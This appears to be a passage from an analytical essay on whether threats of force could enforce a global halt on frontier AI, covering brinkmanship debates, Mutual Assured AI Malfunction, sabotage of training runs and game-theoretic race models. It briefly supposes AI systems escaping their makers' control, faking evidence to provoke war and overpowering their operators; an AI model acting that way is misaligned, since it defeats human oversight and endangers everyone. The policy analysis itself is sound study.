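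Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. They answered before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models. Their answers are a reason to change course, but someone can consider the present risk unacceptable and still think that threatening war would be worse.

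### The brinkmanship critique

Soon after Yudkowsky's 2023 article, the pseudonymous writer titotal posted a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (2023). The writer grants that Yudkowsky's plan may make sense to someone who is nearly certain of extinction, and addresses the post to people who are less certain.

titotal asks readers to imagine that Xi Jinping threatens to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. titotal puts the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. Americans would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. They would probably speed up their AI research, neglect safety and hide their data centres. If China then backed down, it would have gained nothing, and if it attacked, it might start a nuclear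 war. In this scenario *w* rises and *q* is at least as high as *p*, so the third premise fails.

A commenter, RobertM, replied that this is the wrong comparison because an extortionist can always demand more, while a treaty against large training runs has one fixed aim. Leaders who had already signed such a treaty would also be more likely to believe the fear behind it was genuine. Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, expected governments to start with polite requests and move through diplomacy and sanctions before threatening force.

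titotal answered by comparing two treaties that are identical except that one commits its members to bombing data centres in nuclear-armed states. The treaties differ only if a nuclear-armed state starts building and all other pressure fails. This is a useful test, because it stops supporters from crediting the bombs with safety that inspections and chip controls would provide anyway. But it leaves out deterrence: the bombing clause might keep a nuclear-armed state from starting to build. titotal accepts that the clause could work after a disaster in which AI had killed millions of people, since both sides would then see large clusters as weapons.

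The fourth premise is also open to doubt. A world worried enough about AI to risk nuclear war could spend trillions on alignment research, or cut a defiant country off from chips and the internet. It would probably also handle AI more carefully in general, so *p* would be lower than it is today. The commenter Larks objected that societies take murder very seriously and still back the law against it with armed police. That is true, but arresting a murder suspect does not risk nuclear retaliation.

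titotal also objects to bombing a country that never agreed to the ban, such as a Uganda that builds an AI system to look for a cure for a local disease. RobertM compared such a project to forcing other people to play Russian roulette, which no society allows even if the player has an innocent motive. The comparison is fair only if the project itself is about that dangerous. titotal thinks the chance that any single data centre causes the apocalypse is minuscule, and an attacker should count the risk from the building it would hit, not from AI as a whole. Supporters can reply that one unpunished violation would encourage others, but then most of the case for the strike rests on its effect on other countries.

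### Whose estimate decides

The inequality assumes that one person is choosing for everyone, but each government would use its own numbers. Suppose a halt would halve the AI risk and the war figures are those in the table. A government that accepted Hinton's range would favour force, one that accepted the 2023 median of 5% would be indifferent, and one that agreed with LeCun would regard the bombing as an unprovoked attack.

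If every state may strike when its own estimate is high enough, the most frightened state decides for all of them. There are nine nuclear-armed states. If each had a 5% chance of overestimating the danger badly enough to strike by mistake, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 37%

Some leaders would use the risk of extinction as a pretext for war. Daniel_Eth, who defends force as a last resort, admits that governments have used false claims about weapons of mass destruction this way. titotal fears that a hostile AI could fake evidence to persuade the world that a rival was hiding a computing cluster. A state that claimed the right to attack because of a predicted danger would also find it hard to deny that right to its rivals, and many of the most dangerous targets would be American.

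Yudkowsky argues that states will rarely have to use force if everyone knows the rule in advance. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he compares this to tax law, under which people know they will be left alone if they pay. He wants force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He would treat a secret North Korean data centre built from stolen chips the same way as the Russian cluster in his earlier example, though he doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons. He blames vague warnings for past wars, including Hitler's invasion of Poland, which on one view happened partly because Hitler read Britain's diplomatic language as weakness.

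Clarity does have a cost. The added risk of war is roughly the chance of a violation, times the chance that the enforcers then strike, times the chance that the strike leads to war. A clear threat should make violations rarer, but it also makes a strike more likely after a violation, because the enforcers would lose face if they backed down. Some invented numbers show how this can go:

| | Violation | Strike after a violation | War after a strike | Added risk of war |
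|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threat | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% |
| Clear threat that deters well | 5% | 90% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Clear threat that deters less well | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |

In the last row of the table, the clear threat prevents two-thirds of violations but still makes war more likely. So Yudkowsky's reply works only if nearly every target gives in.

### The benefits of AI that a halt would delay

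Even Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of halting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that AGI under human control could speed up economic growth and cure diseases, and that getting these benefits sooner would be better, all else being equal.

This loss belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality as a further term, *b*. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, again only for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a halt delayed it by twenty years. The delay would lead to 120 million more deaths, or about 1.5% of humanity, so *b* = 0.015. A halt that halved the AI risk would then require *p* above 8%, up from 5%. A ban that left existing models running and exempted medical AI would lead to fewer deaths than this. For someone who counts future generations, a twenty-year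 delay would matter very little.

Another version of the objection is that a halt could itself make the world less safe. *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy* argues that nuclear war will happen sooner or later unless the world finds a way out of its present situation, and that AI might provide one. On this view, an eighty-year halt would leave the world exposed to nuclear war for eighty more years without that help. But the argument assumes that AI would make war less likely, and the evidence about arms racing and nuclear instability mostly suggests that AI makes it more likely, at least at first.

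### The risk of an oppressive enforcer

A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might also be strong enough to oppress people. Yudkowsky replies that in the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Governments slowed the spread without one, and the International Atomic Energy Agency never controlled ordinary people's daily lives. A law against spending billions on smuggled chips to build a superintelligence would affect almost no one.

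This argument is persuasive as long as developing dangerous AI takes billions of dollars and a huge building, which may not be true for long. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have to drop below two chips within two years to give the same protection. Inspectors would then be visiting small businesses and university departments. The draft would address this by banning some research, but that would require close surveillance of scientists.

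In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith writes that his worry about concentrated power applies especially if the same institution also approves the next step in AI development. Whoever controlled that institution would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that state force is often less predictable than Yudkowsky suggests, because governments make exceptions to their own rules.

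Continued AI development could also lead to oppression. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. As with war, the relevant question is how much a halt would add to the existing risk. This matters especially to people who give great weight to future generations, because a permanent worldwide tyranny might be almost as bad as extinction. For them, a halt that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of such a tyranny by the same amount would achieve almost nothing.

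## Whether the threats would be believed

Yudkowsky's clear threat makes war less likely only if nearly every target gives in. A government deciding whether to give in has to guess whether the enforcers would notice if it kept building AI, whether they would dare to attack, and whether the attack would work. It also has to guess whether they would leave it alone if it stopped. Political scientists have studied such guesses since the early Cold War, mostly about nuclear weapons.

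### Making someone stop

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why compellence, or forcing a state to change what it is doing, is usually harder than deterrence. A state can deter by announcing its threat and waiting, and nothing happens unless the other side moves. Compellence requires it to set a deadline and be ready to act when the deadline passes, because otherwise the target can stall forever. Giving in is also more humiliating than being deterred. A government that hasn't invaded its neighbour can say it never planned to, while one that closes its data centres a week after an ultimatum has plainly backed down.

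An enforced halt needs this harder kind of threat against the United States and China, the two states best able to resist it.

Every threat implies a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. In a Belfer Center profile, the political scientist Reid Pauly uses Schelling's example of "Stop or I'll shoot", which implies that the speaker won't shoot someone who stops. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly writes that even severe and highly credible threats can fail if the target doubts that compliance will spare it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro apply the same requirement for credible assurances to both deterrence and compellence in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021).

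A stronger threat tends to weaken the promise not to attack a country that obeys. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book on coercion. Suppose an alliance moves bombers within range of a country's data centres and rehearses a raid on them. The country will be surer that the alliance can attack, but less sure that obeying will prevent an attack.

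A government told to halt AI development has several reasons to doubt a promise that it won't be attacked if it complies. The enforcers might mistake permitted work on old models for a forbidden training run. They might also make more demands after learning that ultimatums succeed, which titotal expected Americans to fear. A new government might drop its predecessor's promise. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require an attacker to announce what would end the attack. This would help with honest misunderstandings, but it wouldn't stop a government that wants a pretext to attack.

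### Why a fast shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that states could have divided between them. James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fight anyway because a state may be unable to commit itself to a bargain that it will later have the power to break. Robert Powell developed this argument in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites him for the point that a shift in power can cause bargaining to fail and war to break out even when both sides have complete information.

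In an invented example, two states share goods worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A war now would cost each state 15 and give each an even chance of taking everything, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 to either side. An equal split is worth 50 to each, so both prefer it.

Suppose one state will have superintelligence next year and could then take everything without a fight. It can promise to keep sharing, but no one could enforce the promise. The most it can hand over before then is this year's 10. That is less than the 35 that attacking is worth to the other state, so the other state attacks now, even though both would have been better off with the split.

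A slower shift makes a deal possible. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year, a war next year would still be worth 0.45 × 90 − 15 = 25.5 to it. The rising state could then avoid war for a year by giving the declining state about 9.5 of this year's 10, and would have to make another offer the following year.

A halt that everyone observed would remove this motive for war by stopping the shift in power, but a halt imposed on only one side would give that side the motive. If the United States destroyed China's data centres and kept training its own models, as in the contest Stokes considers, China would be the declining state and would have a reason to fight before it fell further behind.

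Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises would put its reputation at stake, but a state that could dominate the world might care little about reputation. A large sacrifice up front would be even weaker evidence, because an aggressive state would also make it to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. They find an escrow arrangement more promising, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its word. But the assets might seem trivial compared with what it could gain by breaking its word. Leaders can also be replaced, or change their aims once they have overwhelming power.

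Rivals are easier to reassure if they doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or expect to catch up later. The strongest reassurance Patell and Guest discuss is making the abuse impossible, for example by building only AI that lacks the relevant capabilities, though they think rivals would find this extremely difficult to verify. A halt that also bound the enforcers would reassure rivals in this way, since no state can dominate others with a superintelligence it hasn't built. For rivals to believe it, the enforcers would have to open their own data centres to inspection.

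### The target's choice

Let *B* be what the target gains by continuing if nobody punishes it, and *C* what punishment would cost it. (In the formula at the start, *B* was a chance of catastrophe.) Let *r* be the chance that the enforcers detect a violation and successfully punish it, and *a* the chance that they punish the target even though it complied. On average, continuing is worth (1 − *r*)*B* − *rC* and complying is worth −*aC*. The target therefore complies if

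−*aC* > (1 − *r*)*B* − *rC*

which rearranges to

*r* > (*B* + *aC*) / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the bar that the threat has to clear. Some invented values show how it moves:

| Case | *B* | *C* | *a* | Bar for *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain equals punishment, firm assurance | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gain equals punishment, doubtful assurance | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Severe punishment, firm assurance | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 |
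| Severe punishment, doubtful assurance | 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Attack destroys a cheap project and nothing else | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |

Now split *r* into its parts. Suppose the target thinks there is a 70% chance that the enforcers would detect a violation, a 60% chance that they would then be willing to attack, and an 80% chance that the attack would succeed. Each figure looks respectable, but

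*r* = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34

This is well below 0.5, so the target keeps building. Perfect detection would raise *r* only to 0.48, and a perfectly effective attack only to 0.42. Of the three factors, only a president's willingness to order the attack could raise *r* to 0.5 by itself, and it would have to rise to about 90%.

More severe punishment lowers the bar, but never below *a*, however large *C* becomes. If the target put the chance of punishment despite compliance at 35%, an *r* of 0.34 would be too low however severe the penalty. Rewards can lower the bar more safely. In the second row of the table, benefits worth 3 for complying would reduce the required *r* from 0.60 to 0.45.

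The size of *B* depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone sees no gain in building it, so no threat is needed. But if a leader expects it to bring lasting supremacy, they might put *B* at 90, which with *C* at 10 would set the bar at 0.9, so the threat is weakest against the governments that most need stopping.

Deterrence depends on the target's beliefs, which may be wrong. Even an enforcer that is ready to attack will not deter a target that thinks the threat is a bluff. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the defence analyst Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more to deterrence than how close it really is.

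### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out the most developed plan for deterrence over AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it can dominate them if it succeeds and endangers everyone if it loses control of the AI. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes, and expect each state to hold back because it knows this.

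*Superintelligence Strategy* wants above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Its example is an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state running this process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

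The response would move up a ladder:

1. Espionage against the developer's staff, devices and messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, including the deletion of code.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

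Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt a state could protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage it during construction, or threaten something else the state values.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that great powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), but that it needs upkeep. The paper recommends that states agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that they put large data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, and not harden their AI projects against attack. The model for leaving projects unhardened is the 1972 treaty in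 which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Inspections would separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it complied, to protect its secrets.

MAIM is not a general halt. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". Companies could keep training better models, and the paper's authors want the United States to make more AI chips and use more AI in its armed forces. They also don't intend the standoff to last for decades. After a period of growth and better relations, states would jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion and share the benefits of the resulting superintelligence.

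"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because no state could check that the others had stopped. Supporters of an enforced halt agree. The paper's plan has also become closer to an enforced halt in practice since it was published in March 2025. AI now does a good part of the research at leading companies, so a ban on fully automated research could soon force them to restrict work they already do.

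### Red lines and who can see them

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) is the most detailed critique, and it comes from people who favour a stricter version of the same idea. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and the enforcer must be able to communicate the line and monitor it. The target must believe that the enforcer is able and willing to carry out the threat. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the target must respond to costs and benefits.

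MIRI thinks MAIM's red line does not work as a trigger because research becomes automated gradually. A state could keep advancing without ever giving its rivals a clear moment to object. By the time thousands of AI agents are doing research without people, rivals may have little time to respond. A ban on earlier capabilities would be hard to define, because training a model to be better at ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research.

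Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They argue that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation is a usable red line, and that under most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on words like "reasonable". Yudkowsky used tax law as his model of a predictable rule, but Hendrycks and Khoja consider it fragile because it specifies so much.

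The examples show that some vagueness is compatible with deterrence, but the cyberattack comparison is less helpful than it looks. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down, whereas the shift from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them could happen inside a company over months, and its own staff might disagree about when it happened.

Seeing such a change from abroad is even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state that can't yet see violations can't credibly threaten to punish them. To get inspections, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or other industries, and a target would probably treat that as blackmail.

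Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. They also expect fear of sabotage to push states gradually towards inspections. All this may be true, but it doesn't show that governments can see enough now. If they can't, *r* is just as low even if the race is to blame.

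MIRI instead proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in data centres. These activities are much easier to observe, though how reliably inspectors could observe them is a separate question. The plan would then be an enforced halt, stopping advanced AI development altogether and delaying its benefits. A president would also have to be willing to bomb a building where nothing dangerous had happened yet. If drawing the line earlier raised detection from 0.7 to 0.95 but cut willingness from 0.6 to 0.4, *r* would fall from 0.34 to 0.30.

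### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers watch training closely and can restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about a US-China AI race, the two sides often sabotaged each other, but the MIRI analyst had not yet seen sabotage, or even physical strikes, stop AI development. The exercises were few, and their results partly reflect the organisers' assumptions.

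*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a related objection. Hendrycks and Khoja quote it as saying that a state which stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid an attack. The last row of the table covers this case. If an attack destroys only a cheap project, the enforcers need a success rate above 90%. Losing a project that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be a bigger penalty, so the required success rate would be lower. But to add to the penalty, enforcers have to threaten things other than AI, which brings them closer to war.

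Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Small attacks would show a determined rival that worse might follow. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking anyone. If it continued in secret, others would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. They also point out that the supply chain for AI hardware is fragile enough for powerful states to block it for months or years.

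This defence is reasonable for a plan meant to slow the most dangerous work, but it is less useful to supporters of an enforced halt, who need that work to stop. A government that expected sabotage to delay its work by six months might start six months earlier.

### Nuclear-armed targets

Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, since the other side could smuggle bombs into cities. A country with an overwhelming lead in AI would therefore still have limited power to coerce a nuclear state over something that state considers vital.

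He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet American military superiority has not forced it to give up its weapons or change its other policies.

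If China regarded its AI industry as vital, it could raise the stakes in the same way after an American threat, and the United States could do so after a Chinese one. The enforcer would then have to show that it cared more about stopping the project than the target cared about keeping it. The allies Yudkowsky imagines meet that standard by definition, since they would bomb a Russian cluster even if they were certain of a nuclear reply, but real leaders might not.

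Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals probably discourage large physical attacks on American or Chinese AI infrastructure, but that some smaller attacks would fall below the level that risks a nuclear response. Nobody can be sure where that level is. An enforcer could therefore prefer covert sabotage, which it is more willing to carry out, though it does less damage. If detection is 0.7, covert sabotage with a willingness of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.3 gives an *r* of 0.19. Bombing with a willingness of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.9 gives 0.13. Both are far below the bar of 0.5, though the real numbers could be higher.

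Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" and doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent. They add that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and that people will come to accept sabotage as self-defence once governments understand the danger. This explains why an enforcer might feel entitled to act, but leaves open what it should do when a nuclear-armed target threatens to hit back, which is the harder part of the objection.

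Fearon's argument also implies that states have less reason to risk war by attacking, because coming second in the race to AGI is bad but survivable if a rival's AGI can't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. This reasoning covers only AI that its makers control. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that itself threatens people, and a nuclear arsenal would offer little protection against an AI that had escaped its makers' control.

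### Pressure to strike early

A credible threat can also lead the target to attack first, or the enforcer to attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a warning from Rehman and colleagues that a state with poor intelligence might sabotage a rival before there was any need. They add that Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. But they again attribute these dangers to the race itself. They think an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would make a panicked attack less likely than it is now. If talks failed, they argue, a small early attack would at least show the rival that it had crossed a line.

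The rival could read that message differently. A company whose training run keeps failing might blame an enemy for ordinary faults, or a government might mistake a minor cyberattack for the start of a larger one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. But MAIM can deter states only if everyone knows that states are ready to carry out sabotage, and an attack that nobody notices can't warn anyone. In April 2025 MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, no one could yet see threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. If MAIM is already the normal state of affairs, its supporters need to explain why these aren't visible.

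Targets can also resist in ways that would undo parts of the plan. Mueller lists hardening, deception, spare capacity and threats of retaliation. He adds that a state can make an attack look riskier by placing likely targets near civilians, the opposite of the MAIM proposal to build in remote areas. An unscrupulous government that fears bombing might well build in a city instead.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have proposed making attacks less tempting instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the systems around AI more resilient, without disrupting American progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND-linked newsletter, recommends resilience, mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war.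 Resilience could well reduce the risk of war, but it would also make sabotage less likely to work, so a government can't fully pursue it while relying on MAIM or an enforced halt.

### How likely preventive war is

Experts disagree widely about whether states would go to war over AI. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and RAND researchers at the low one, without giving figures for either. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways the race could lead to a preventive war and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

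Mueller's chapter helps explain the low estimate. States and leaders have always had plenty of enemies, yet wars between states are rare, especially in the past 80 years, and leaders tend to avoid risks they recognise as large. China might also prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they learn and put it to better use. In that case, attacking them would leave China worse off.

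The low estimate depends on leaders not being desperate. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they expected to lose the race decisively. Import AI, a newsletter that discussed the RAND paper, concluded that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in very powerful AI. Campaigners for a halt are trying to spread that belief. They also hope to convince leaders that nobody could control such an AI, which would make building it less tempting, but a leader could believe in very powerful AI and still think someone could control it.

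If preventive war is unlikely, an enforced halt is less likely to lead to war, but the threat behind it is also harder to believe. If Burdette and Demelash are right that states would seldom attack to keep a rival from reaching AGI, a rival that knows this has good reason to ignore the threat. The threat is easier to believe if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, but only because governments are then already much closer to carrying it out.

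## What models of AI races predict about a threatened halt

A government deciding whether to obey a threat also has to guess what its rivals will do. It may fall behind for good if it stops and they carry on, but a mild threat may be enough to make it stop if it trusts them to stop too. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this, whose results depend on what others choose. Most models of AI races are used to find an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

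### How a race wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

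A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

1 − µ / (*e* × *n*)

or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*. A large µ means that skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

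| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk in this model. Knowing rivals' capabilities raises it too, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. However, extra teams can lower the risk slightly if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

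By the formula's rough test, a threat that drives one of four equal teams out of the race lowers the risk only if enmity among the remaining three rises by less than a third. Bombing a competitor's data centre could well raise enmity by more than that, but nobody has measured it on the formula's scale.

The result about knowledge doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because these teams choose their safety level once and so can't make a deal or respond when someone breaks it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end.

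If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can settle at the speed of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Each firm can deter the other from breaking the slower pace by threatening to race forever after any breach. This threat is credible without military force because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races.

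This is encouraging for pacing, but the result depends on how far behind safety research is at the start. If it is already far behind, the leading firm in the model keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up. A pause also leaves existing AI in use, so AI that is already ahead of safety research remains dangerous until the research catches up.

### When a penalty produces restraint

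In the table below, two states can each race or stop. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to describe the view of people who favour racing. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

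Now suppose an enforcer imposes an expected penalty, *x*, on any state that races. The penalty is an expected one because, as in the compliance inequality, the target discounts a threat it doubts. An attack that would lower a state's payoff by 5 counts as a penalty of only 1.7 if the state puts the chance of a successful attack at 34%.

| Expected penalty | Racing while the other stops (stopping gives 3) | Racing while the other races (stopping gives 0) | Equilibrium |
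|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Both race |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Both race |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Both stop, or both race |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Both stop |

A penalty of 0.5 is worse than none, because both states keep racing and also suffer the damage. Between 1 and 2, each state wants to stop if the other stops and race if the other races, which is a trust dilemma. A state then stops if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is above 2 − *x*, where *x* is the penalty. That threshold is 50% at a penalty of 1.5 and 20% at 1.8. Above 2, a state stops whatever it expects the other to do.

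So a penalty can make up for missing trust, but only if it is large enough. The table is also based on an enforcer outside the race that punishes both states equally. In practice, the United States and China would have to punish each other. Barnett and Scher think stability requires each state to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Without that, only one state faces the penalty.

### A halt that binds one country

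If only A faces a penalty of 2.5 for racing, A stops while B races, and the payoffs are 0 for A and 4 for B. A national ban creates this kind of one-sided penalty, and so does a strike campaign by a state that keeps training its own models. A strike campaign would also give A the declining state's motive for war.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a one-sided pause can happen without any penalty. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses has none. They measure the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. Suppose the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. For two evenly matched states, the formulas then give three ranges:

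- If a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

The outcome changes if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader then pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

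The chance of catastrophe is then 38% of 15%, or about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. A one-sided pause lowers the risk in this model because the "paused" state can still win. It keeps developing AI, slowly and with full precautions, which is closer to pacing than to a halt. A leader under an enforced halt could not win. If the laggard eventually finished, the risk would return to 15%, and the halt would only have delayed it by the time the laggard needed to catch up.

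Roussel and colleagues based the 15% assumption on surveys of researchers' opinions. If it were 5%, the boundaries for evenly matched states would move from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.9 and 5.2. Nobody has measured how leaders weigh a catastrophe against a victory either, so the model can't be used to determine which range the United States and China are in.

A halt that binds both leading states at least avoids handing the lead from one to the other, though countries further behind could still catch up.

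### The argument that racing defeats itself

Some writers think states need little or no penalty to deter them from racing, because racing is already against their interests. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two beliefs that people use to justify racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman show that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

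The first danger is preventive war. The racing state would find it hard to keep a huge project secret. Rivals can copy the work and keep up if their spies get in, but have more reason to attack if they don't. Rivals who expect to win might also hold back, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

A state that avoids war still has to control the AI it builds. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its maker's army. It could give its maker that much of a military lead only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the control methods worked, the few people in charge of the AI would have the means to overthrow their own government. This seriously weakens the argument that the United States should race to protect democracy.

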